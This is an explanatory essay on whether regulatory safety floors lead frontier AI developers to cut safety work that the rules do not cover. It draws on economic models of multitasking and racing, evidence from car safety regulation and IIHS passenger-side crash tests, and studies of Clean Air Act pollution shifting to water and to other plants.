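# Competition on the safety measures that AI regulation does not cover

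## How a safety rule can move cost-cutting to what it leaves out

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has limited money, staff and computing power, which it divides between making its models more capable and making them safe. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it against theft, monitoring what it does when the company's own staff use it, and researching why models misbehave. Governments have begun to require some of this work, but a legal rule can require only the parts that an inspector can describe and check.

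A *floor* is a minimum level of safety that a rule requires of every firm. *Covered safety* means the measures named in the rule and checked under it, and *uncovered safety* means anything else a developer does or could do to limit harm. Developers who compete with each other and must all pay for covered safety may try to save money on uncovered safety. Economists studied versions of this problem in schools, building contracts and consumer goods long before AI regulation.

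### Why developers in a race may want a floor

In a *race*, companies gain by arriving before their rivals, so time spent on safety puts them at a disadvantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that responsible development costs money and may lose a company the advantage of being first. Companies that would all prefer a safer industry can therefore each underinvest in safety, because any company that slowed down alone could fall behind. The paper adds that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that the pressure is much weaker without one.

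In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) formalised the argument in a model where firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. When the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may back industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

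In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the heads of two frontier developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

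A legal minimum deals with part of this problem, because no rival can gain by skipping a measure that the law requires of everyone. But the reward for being first is as large as before, and the result can disappoint in three ways.

*Substitution* means cutting uncovered safety in response to a rule on covered safety. For example, a law might require developers to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, and a developer might staff those tests with the people who used to monitor its internal systems. *Compliance as a ceiling* means that firms which did more than the minimum, or would have, stop at the minimum. A developer that used to test for six weeks might cut its testing to two because the law requires only two. *Risk compensation* means using up part of a safety gain by behaving more riskily. A developer might run every required test properly, after which its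 managers feel entitled to move to the next, larger model sooner. A regulator who requires more safety measures may well reduce substitution but do nothing about risk compensation.

### Measured and unmeasured tasks

The standard economic treatment of substitution is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test. Either side can be right, depending on a condition that Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out.

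An employer pays a worker who has two tasks, one measurable and one that nobody can measure. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each and bears a private cost that depends on both. Suppose the measurement is exact. The best bonus for the measured task is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of unmeasured effort rises with each extra unit of measured effort, and C₂₂ is how much it rises with each extra unit of unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained, and the formula subtracts the value of that lost effort.

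When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly to nothing. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself. So strong incentives for measurable work do not always harm the work that can't be measured. In one of the paper's examples, a home builder's punctuality is easy to measure, but the care they take can't be measured. If a job done without care is worthless, and care and punctuality draw on the same hours, the best contract includes no bonus for punctuality.

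Unlike a bonus, a safety floor creates a very strong incentive up to the required level and none beyond it. It can still draw attention away from work it doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks, and this reasoning also applies to safety rules. A rule doesn't reward the safety measures it leaves out. Speed is probably what competes with those measures most inside an AI company, which suggests that limiting speed could protect safety measures that no inspector knows how to check.

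### Two developers and a hundred units

To see how large the effect can be, suppose two developers each have 100 units of resources to divide among covered safety *c*, uncovered safety *u* and speed *s*. The winner gets a prize V, and each developer's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of both speeds. Safety is also worth (V/32)(ln c + ln u) to the developer, through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. Because of the logarithms, each additional unit of either kind of safety is worth less than the one before.

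When both developers run at the same speed *s*, one more unit of speed adds V/(4s) to a developer's expected prize, and one more unit of uncovered safety adds V/(32u). A developer shifts resources until the two gains are equal, at u = s/8. The same reasoning gives c = s/8 for covered safety. With 100 units to spend, each developer chooses c = u = 10 and s = 80.

If a rule then requires c to be at least 30, the developer has 70 units left. It still divides them so that u = s/8, which gives u = 7.8 and s = 62.2. Of the 20 extra units of covered safety, 17.8 come from speed and 2.2 from uncovered safety.

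With the same numbers, a common rule is more appealing than acting alone. A developer that went to c = 30 alone would cut its chance of winning from 50 to about 44 percent and lose about 3.6 percent of V overall. If the rule makes both do it, each keeps a 50 percent chance and gains about 2.6 percent of V.

The rule has raised total safety from 20 to 37.8, but the weaker of the two dimensions has fallen from 10 to 7.8. Whether the world is safer depends on how harms combine. If each neglected area produces its own accidents and the harms add up, the rule is a clear success. If harm depends on the weakest point, as it does with a thief who tries every door, the rule has made matters worse by about a fifth. For AI, which case applies very likely differs from one danger to the next.

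The size of the cut also depends on how we assume the developer values the two kinds of safety. The formula above is the same as V/16 times the logarithm of their geometric mean. The geometric mean could be replaced with the ordinary average, so that any unit of safety is as good as any other, or with the lesser of the two, so that extra safety in one area is useless unless the other area matches it. All three versions lead to 20 units of safety and a speed of 80 when there is no rule, but their results differ once there is a floor.

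| How the developer values safety | c | u | s | c + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (geometric mean) | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Floor of 30, ordinary average | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Floor of 30, geometric mean | 30 | 7.8 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Floor of 30, lesser of the two | 30 | 14 | 56 | 44 |

With the ordinary average, the developer already has more safety than it would have chosen, so it drops the uncovered kind entirely. Uncovered safety rises with the lesser of the two, because the 30 compulsory units don't benefit the developer unless it raises uncovered safety towards that level. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's distinction between competing and complementary tasks. For a rule-writer, it suggests that a requirement which also makes unrequired safety work cheaper, as detailed logging does for monitoring, may be a safer choice than one that only takes up engineers' time.

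The example simplifies a lot. Real developers can raise more capital when a rule costs them money, which would reduce the pressure to cut costs elsewhere. Effort can also move between companies, not just within one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a model in which a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to application builders can reduce safety.

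### Firms that already did more than the minimum

Both developers in the example start out identical, so it leaves out the case where one is more careful than the other and might become less careful. Economists have studied that case as the problem of minimum quality standards, and their models give different results.

In several models of minimum quality standards, every firm raises its quality. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) models two firms whose products differ only in quality. A standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, and the higher-quality firm then improves too. Prices fall, sales grow and total welfare rises, but industry profits shrink because the products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. Both firms' quality rises in the same way in an earlier model by Ronnen (1991).

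Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result for the leader. In his model products also differ in brand and design, so some buyers prefer one firm whatever its quality. Each firm's most profitable quality now falls when its rival's quality rises, since there is less business to win by being better. In one of his numerical cases without a rule, the better firm chooses a quality of 4/9 and the worse firm chooses 1/9. A standard of 1/6 lifts the worse firm to that level, and the better firm drops to 5/12. The drop is only 6 percent, but the better firm has most of the customers, and the average quality that people buy falls slightly, from 0.333 to 0.323.

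A standard can have this effect even if both firms already exceed it. Garella considers a newcomer whose quality buyers cannot judge. With the standard in place, buyers know the newcomer cannot be terrible, so the established firm's reputation is worth less and it cuts back on quality.

Frontier AI models differ in brand, style and special strengths, which puts them nearer to Garella's setting than to the other. But his better firm stays above the minimum, so his result is a weak form of firms treating compliance as a ceiling. A more serious limitation is that in all of these economic models, buyers can see quality, at least imperfectly, and pay for it. Much of AI safety protects people who never bought the product, so a leading firm that invests in it has less commercial reason to continue, with or without a standard.

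In the model of Lutz and colleagues, if a high-quality firm commits to its quality level before the regulator sets a standard, the regulator sets a weaker one and welfare falls. This is presumably because a stricter standard could no longer push the firm to raise its quality. Voluntary safety commitments made in the years before a law therefore have a downside, even when the company keeps them.

A required minimum can also act as a ceiling for psychological reasons, because people who would have given freely may give only what someone demands. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player had 120 units and chose how many to pass to a second player, who received double that number. The second player could first set a minimum. The average transfer was 23 with no minimum and 17.5 with a minimum of 10.

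Later work suggests that this is much less of a concern for a general law. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times with 364 people and mostly found small effects, rarely large enough to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. They also note that the negative reaction disappeared in a variant of the original study where the minimum came from outside and the second player had no say in it. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, found that people held back only when one side imposed the minimum on the other, and not when it could fall on either. A law that binds every developer resembles the cases where people did not hold back. The comparison with companies is loose, because the participants were students playing for small sums, but lost competitive advantage seems a more likely reason than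 resentment for companies to do no more than the law requires.

### When a safety gain buys more speed

In the two-developer example, the floor slowed both firms down because it used up resources. Risk compensation works in the opposite direction. Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the chance per unit of time (the hazard) of a disaster that ends profits for both. A firm keeps going as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard it faces, so anything that lowers the hazard leads it to go further before stopping.

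In a simple case, each firm's profit is its share of the two firms' combined technology, and the hazard is a constant λ. At equal technology levels *t*, profits grow at the rate 1/(2t), so competition can push the firms no further than t = 1/(2λ). The accumulated hazard at that point, λt, is one half, so the chance of disaster along the way is about 39 percent. If the hazard is halved, the firms can go twice as far, and the chance of disaster at the new limit is still about 39 percent, because all of the safety gain has turned into extra capability. If the profit from further progress falls off faster than in this case, the firms give back only part of the gain.

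*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and face danger only when the technology gets ahead of what safety research has made safe. As in Fudenberg and Koh, a low hazard favours racing. But faster progress in safety research favours both firms holding back, though racing always remains possible. So a rule's effect on racing seems to depend on the kind of safety it brings about. Making it less deadly to go beyond what is safe encourages firms to do so, while continually expanding what is safe gives them a reason to wait.

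### Telling substitution from cuts that were coming anyway

A fall in uncovered safety after a law takes effect can look like substitution even if the law didn't cause it. In the two-developer example, uncovered safety falls from 10 to 7.7 without any law if the prize grows relative to the developer's own stake in safety, so that the weight on safety is V/44 instead of V/32. The other kind of safety also drops to 7.7, and speed rises to 84.6.

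A developer may cut safety measures that a rule does not cover because competitive pressure has grown, or because the rule has led it to shift resources to covered measures. Telling these causes apart requires looking at the rest of its budget. Growing competitive pressure also reduces spending on covered safety and increases spending on speed. A shift caused by the rule increases spending on covered safety, while spending on speed falls or stays the same.

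Pressure will often increase at the same time as a rule takes effect. With the stronger pressure and the floor of 30, uncovered safety falls to 5.8. The rule's effect is the difference between that level and the 7.7 of a developer under the same pressure with no floor. Of the total fall of 4.2, pressure therefore accounts for 2.3 and the rule for 1.9. Someone who compared only the levels before and after would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the rule.

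That comparison is hard to find because a uniform rule binds every developer, and an exempt developer would still be competing with the others. Differences in how much the rule requires developers to change can help. A developer that already met the standard has no new expense, so if it cuts uncovered safety as deeply as one that had to triple its covered spending, substitution is a poor explanation for either cut. If the standard acted as a ceiling, the first developer's covered safety would fall. Within one company, substitution should most affect work that uses the same people and computers as the required measures, and largely spare the rest. Timing is less reliable evidence, since firms can adjust before a law takes effect, and a leader may have chosen its earlier level of safety partly to influence the standard. The most direct evidence would be internal staffing and computing records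 showing that engineers moved from unrequired work to the required tests, together with a record of who made that decision and the reason they gave at the time.

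## Car safety rules and tests: how drivers and manufacturers responded

Cars provide evidence about both the people who use a safety measure and the companies that build it. Drivers in safer cars may take more risks, an effect called risk compensation, and manufacturers may strengthen only the parts of a car that crash tests cover. Economists have debated the size of risk compensation for fifty years without agreeing on it. There is much less evidence on manufacturers, but it is easier to interpret because engineers can crash both sides of the same model and compare the results.

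### Peltzman's claim of a complete offset

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the devices had not reduced highway deaths.

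The engineers had assumed that people would drive the safer cars exactly as they drove the old ones. Peltzman treated driving as a trade-off between the risk of dying and "driving intensity", his term for speed, thrills and whatever else a driver can get by giving up some safety. In his model, a safer car makes intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, gives a simple model in which drivers of safer cars drive more intensely and cancel the whole reduction in accident risk. Driving intensity *v* equals S × r, where S is the safety of the car and r is the risk of an accident. The driver likes intensity, dislikes risk, and maximises (1 − r) × v, which equals S × r(1 − r) and is highest at r = 0.5 whatever the value of S. If S doubles from 1 to 2, an engineer who expects intensity to stay at 0.5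 predicts that the risk will halve to 25 percent. But the driver doubles the intensity to 1, so the risk stays at 50 percent. The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.

This result holds only if the driver always wants more intensity. Suppose instead that the same driver never wants to exceed an intensity of 0.6 in any car, because of traffic, speed limits or contentment. Doubling S then raises intensity only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the risk falls to 30 percent. The driver gives back a fifth of the risk reduction that the engineer promised. The size of the offset therefore has to be estimated from data.

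A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so if people in safer cars take more risks, more people outside cars should die. Peltzman reported this pattern in national figures over time, with some occupants' lives saved but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. He conceded in his abstract that cross-section data, which compare different places rather than different years, did not show it. Peltzman (1975) was more guarded in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer policy study from that December, and described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

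Other researchers soon attacked the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for trends over time and found them unstable. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both the theory of driver behaviour and the figures, and concluded that the standards had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

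Peltzman came to have a low opinion of the study's statistics. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He also says his critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response and dispute only its size. That is a fair description of most later work, though it isn't quite true of Robertson.

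### What happened after seat-belt laws

The 1960s rules applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no comparison group. Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allowed much better comparisons because states adopted them at different times. New York's took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav compared each state before and after its seat belt law, using data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 and allowing for national trends. They also had data on belt use, but people may buckle up more when driving is dangerous, which would make belts look harmful. To avoid this bias, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that the laws caused.

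Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Each 10 percent increase in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3 percent. There was no statistically significant change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or in the number of accidents in a smaller set of data from 17 states.

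Cohen and Einav's figures also show how earlier researchers could have reached the opposite conclusion. When they did not adjust for lasting differences between states, 10 percent more belt use was associated with 1.6 percent more deaths outside cars, much as Peltzman would have predicted. When they compared each state with itself over time, it was associated with 1.2 percent fewer. When they looked only at changes in belt use due to the laws, the estimate was 0.4 percent fewer, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

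Even at the pessimistic end of that range, higher belt use prevents many more deaths than it causes. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year in this period. A 10 percent increase in belt use would therefore save about 465 occupants and, at worst, cause just under 100 deaths outside the car. This part of the offset is at most about a fifth of the lives saved, and it may well be zero. The 465 is the net change in occupant deaths, so it already includes any extra risk that belted drivers imposed on themselves.

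*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the earlier results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. A few alternative estimates did show one. In three of the four versions that gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from a weaker law to one that let police stop unbelted drivers. It is therefore hard to rule out that deaths outside cars offset a modest part of the laws' benefit in some places.

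Still, belt laws saved fewer lives than engineers had expected. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and police accident reports suggest belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states suggest about 10 percent. They trust the lower figure. Crash tests can't show how drivers respond to feeling safer, and police reports leave out crashes that careful drivers avoided.

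But the two sets of numbers measure different things, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge. The high numbers compare one person's chance of surviving a crash with and without a belt. The low numbers relate a state's death rate to the share of its people who wear belts, and many already wore them. A fairer comparison applies both to the same change. If a belt reduces the wearer's risk by 45 percent and nobody drives differently, raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent should reduce occupant deaths by about 14 percent. For the same rise, Cohen and Einav estimate 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved, or 4 to 9 percent of occupant deaths. Riskier driving could explain some of the remaining gap, as could the tendency of cautious people to obey the law first, which leaves the most reckless drivers unbelted.

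### Airbags, brakes and people who drive for a living

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers instead of states. The sample was 1,307 people in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, before the government made airbags compulsory. During those years, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes, which prevent skidding. Careful people were more likely to buy either device, so the researchers modelled purchases and accidents together, using insurance discounts and previous ownership to help predict purchases. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and his colleagues took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

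The data are too thin to support the inference by Winston and colleagues that drivers offset much of the safety benefit of airbags. Only 16 accidents in the sample involved an evident injury or worse. Airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by an estimated 20 percent or so, but the standard error was 25 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of two thirds to an increase of a quarter. Winston and colleagues infer considerable offsetting because an engineering forecast put the reduction at up to 40 percent. Elsewhere, however, their paper gives 40 percent as the forecast for deaths and 20 percent as the forecast for injuries. If those figures are right, the estimate matches the forecast and gives no evidence of offsetting.

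Other studies of ordinary drivers suggest an offset but do not establish it. Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996) describes work by the economist Steven Peterson and two colleagues, who found that drivers of cars with airbags had more accidents and caused more of them, enough to cancel the airbags' benefit to those drivers. Later researchers suspected that the result came from including rental cars. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, examined individual accident reports and concluded that safer conditions probably make driving both less attentive and more aggressive. His evidence has the weakness Maheshri and Winston describe, since accident reports leave out people who avoid accidents.

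The more striking examples involve professional drivers. Winston and colleagues cite research finding that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race rose.

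Drivers offset at most part of the safety gain from seat-belt laws by driving more dangerously, and the best evidence is consistent with no offset at all. The offset is probably larger where people can feel a device working, as they can with brakes, and where they gain from going faster. An AI developer in a race is more like a stock-car driver than a commuter, and some economists model such developers as speeding up when safety improves, so the evidence from commuters may be too reassuring.

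### The side of the car that nobody crashed

Manufacturers respond to safety tests differently, because they know in advance exactly what the test will be. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires a manufacturer to earn a good rating, or any rating at all, but the ratings matter because buyers can see them and because IIHS gives awards to the best models.

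In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of a car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The test simulates the corner of a car striking a tree or a utility pole. The main structure at the front of a typical car misses the barrier, so the test is harder than earlier ones, and at first most models earned poor or marginal ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened the compartment around the driver, and some extended the bumper or lengthened the side airbags. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

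IIHS had chosen the driver's side because a car always has a driver but often has no passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. To find out how well the new designs protected passengers, IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, each with a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Did the two sides look alike? | How the passenger side compared |
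|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Same structure; dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion; door hinge pillar tore off |
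| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion; door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. In the RAV4 and the Rogue, engineers who took off the bumper covers could see that the two sides differed. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but had much more intrusion on the passenger side. IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used a different material, or a few more millimetres of it, on the driver's side only. IIHS concluded that it could not rely on visual checks to find such differences.

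The other three vehicles had similar structures on both sides. Some difference is normal in any car because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be ordinary variation between tests. Four of the seven vehicles had a large structural difference between the two sides, while three manufacturers had provided roughly equal protection although no rating rewarded it.

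These results don't show that passengers became less safe, because IIHS compared the two sides of the same car, not the passenger side before and after 2012. A manufacturer that strengthens only the driver's side has neglected the passenger, but substitution in the strict sense would mean weakening the passenger's side, or cancelling plans to improve it, to pay for the driver's. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, according to its chief research officer, David Zuby.

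An older IIHS test showed almost no gap between the two sides. In the moderate overlap test, 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, on the driver's side. When IIHS ran it on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well enough for a good rating, even though the RAV4 had done badly in the small overlap test. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, linked this to the global market. Many models are also sold in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody was running it on the right side. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that one authority's tests can check what another's leave out when manufacturers sell the same design in both markets.

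### Once the passenger side counted

IIHS announced in June 2016 that it might begin to rate the passenger side, and published the first ratings in October 2017. A car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to earn IIHS's highest award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports on the first 13 cars, all of which had good ratings for the driver side. On the passenger side, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None was rated poor or marginal for structure. Many had better passenger airbags, which IIHS thought manufacturers had designed with two tests in mind, its own and one that the government was considering.

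The rise from one good rating among seven vehicles to ten among thirteen probably overstates the improvement, because the first group were small SUVs and the second were midsize cars. Some models also still gave way more on the passenger side than on the driver's side. The Mazda 6 gave way by up to 9 inches on the passenger side and 5 on the driver's side, and the Volkswagen Passat by 7 and 4. Subaru's Outback was among the best of the midsize cars, while its Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year.

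Still, some manufacturers responded within sixteen months of a warning that IIHS might extend its ratings. Their task was easy by the standards of safety regulation, since the new test was a mirror image of one they had already learned to pass. IIHS also knew exactly what its earlier test had left out. To rate more cars than it had time to crash, IIHS let manufacturers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, which it occasionally audited.

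IIHS took longer to test protection in the back seat. It had run the moderate overlap test since 1995, and for years nearly every new model had earned a good rating. In 2022 it added a dummy behind the driver, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs it tested this way earned one. The back seat had become no more dangerous, but manufacturers had improved the airbags and belts in the front, where the dummies were, and had rarely put the same equipment in the back.

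## The US Clean Air Act: pollution moved to water and to other plants

The crash tests on the passenger side of small SUVs revealed neglect, but they could not show that passengers had become less safe. American air pollution rules allow a stronger test of substitution, because they are stricter for some factories than for similar ones elsewhere, and large factories must report each year what they release into air, water and land. If a factory reduces its air pollution by releasing more waste into a river, the reports should show it.

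### Strict rules in one county, lighter rules in the next

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common air pollutants, including particulate matter (tiny particles such as dust and soot). If even one monitor in a county exceeds a limit, the EPA can declare that the county has failed to meet it, and the state must then write a plan to clean up the air. The plan typically sets a negotiated emissions limit for individual factories and may require specific equipment. A factory that makes the same product in a county that meets the limits faces lighter rules.

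Comparing the two factories is fair only if the first factory's own emissions did not cause the stricter rules. This is a reasonable assumption for particulates. Industry produces about a quarter of them in an average county, and most of the rest comes from sources such as vehicles and road dust, so one factory's emissions rarely determine whether its county fails the standard.

The reports go into the Toxic Release Inventory, a public EPA database. For each large plant and each year, it records how many pounds of each of 689 chemicals the plant released into air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal or treatment. It also names the parent company, so researchers can follow pollution from one plant to another within the same firm.

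### What regulated plants did with their waste

In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) used the inventory to test whether air rules shift pollution elsewhere. A longer draft with the same title, Gibson (2016), covers 1992 to 2014 and describes the method.

Earlier researchers had usually counted every plant in a failing county as regulated. Gibson found that only plants within about a kilometre of a failing monitor had noticeably cut their air emissions, so he counted a plant as regulated only if it stood within 1.07 kilometres of one. He compared each regulated plant's emissions with its own earlier emissions, allowing for the general trend at other plants. State officials had apparently concentrated on the plants closest to the failing monitors, so they too were working to a measured target.

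Regulated plants cut their particulate emissions into the air by 38 percent. Their releases into water rose by 105 percent, and their ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177 percent. The ratio covers only plants that reported both, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two figures. Releases onto land showed no clear change.

The doubling is smaller than it sounds, because plants released about six times as many pounds into the air as into water. If these averages applied to a plant that had released 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water, it would now release about 372 into the air and 205 into water. The 105-pound increase in water would be equivalent to almost half of the 228 pounds kept out of the air.

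Some of this shift happens even when a plant has not decided to neglect water pollution. A common way to clean exhaust gas is a wet scrubber, which sprays liquid through the gas to trap the particles and leaves dirty liquid behind. Gibson cites a newspaper report of a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the waste into the Allegheny River. Here the equipment that satisfies the rule creates the uncovered harm, whereas in the two-developer example uncovered safety fell because the rule used up part of a fixed budget.

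Water pollution was partly regulated, but the priority list under the Clean Water Act named only 126 chemicals. Officials writing air permits also had little reason to object to controls that moved pollution into water. EPA guidance called such side effects "normal and assumed to be reasonable" and advised that they should rarely rule out a control technology.

As a check, Gibson looked at plants that were near a failing monitor but released nothing into the air. The air rules gave these plants no reason to change, and their water emissions did not rise noticeably. The main estimate is imprecise, though. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 6 percent increase in water emissions to almost a quadrupling, and the increase is not statistically significant at some other cut-off distances.

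### Emissions at the same company's other plants

A company can also respond by producing more where the rules are lighter. Gibson found that regulating an average plant raised air emissions by 11 percent at the same firm's plants in counties that met the air quality standard.

The 2016 draft estimated this increase at 13 percent, enough to offset 57 percent of the firm's reductions. An average regulated firm had 1.4 regulated plants, each releasing 8,970 pounds a year beforehand, so a 38 percent cut removed 4,772 pounds. It also had 21 plants in the same broad industry in cleaner counties, each releasing 717 pounds a year. Releases from those 21 plants rose by 13 percent for each regulated plant the firm owned, which added 2,740 pounds.

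The published article's abstract gives the lower leakage rate and no longer mentions the 57 percent. Using 11 percent in the draft's calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives an offset of about 49 percent. Both figures are very uncertain, because the margin of error on the draft's leakage rate alone would allow an offset of anywhere from about an eighth of the reduction to all of it.

Later work supports the existence of this leakage but does not settle its size. In *Intrafirm Leakage*, Samy Soliman (2020) studied the stricter ozone standard that put about 200 more counties under regulation in 2004. He considered the inventory's parent-company names unreliable, so he rebuilt the list of which firm owned which plant. He estimated that higher emissions at unregulated plants and the relocation of whole plants fully offset the cuts at regulated plants.

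Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, studied the original rules of the 1970s using confidential census records instead of the inventory. Over twenty years, employment at regulated plants fell by 26 percent relative to unregulated ones. According to their economic model, about 40 percent of this relative decline came from growth in unregulated places, not from shrinkage in regulated ones. The model also implies that the rules saved roughly 10,500 lives a year after allowing for the leakage.

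Leakage between plants depends on some plants being exempt, so a rule that binds every AI developer everywhere would not cause it. Leakage is more relevant to a rule that binds a company in only one country or for only some of its models. The shift from air to water is closer to the main worry about AI rules, because it happened within regulated plants.

### Why an earlier study found no shift to water

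In *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (2003), the economist Michael Greenstone looked for the same shift in the iron and steel industry between 1987 and 1997. He found that mills in failing counties reduced their total emissions of the regulated pollutants, and that releases into the air fell by roughly as much as releases into everything else. He found little evidence that the rules had increased pollution of water or land.

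Much of the disagreement probably comes from which plants each study counts as regulated. Greenstone compared whole counties. If only plants close to a failing monitor have to change anything, a county average combines a few plants that responded strongly with many that did nothing. When Gibson used whole counties with his own data, the effects on water and land were also small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. He had chosen his one-kilometre cut-off by looking at air emissions, so the choice did not guarantee that he would find a rise in water emissions.

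Greenstone also measured changes from year to year, while Gibson compared levels before and after. A plant that installs a filter cuts its emissions once and then holds them steady, so averaging yearly changes over a long period makes the cut look small. Greenstone's period also included 1990 to 1991, when reported pollution rose sixfold because the reporting rules had changed. Gibson left those years out. Greenstone also had no data on output. If regulated mills made less steel, all their releases would tend to fall, which could hide a shift from air to water pollution per ton of steel.

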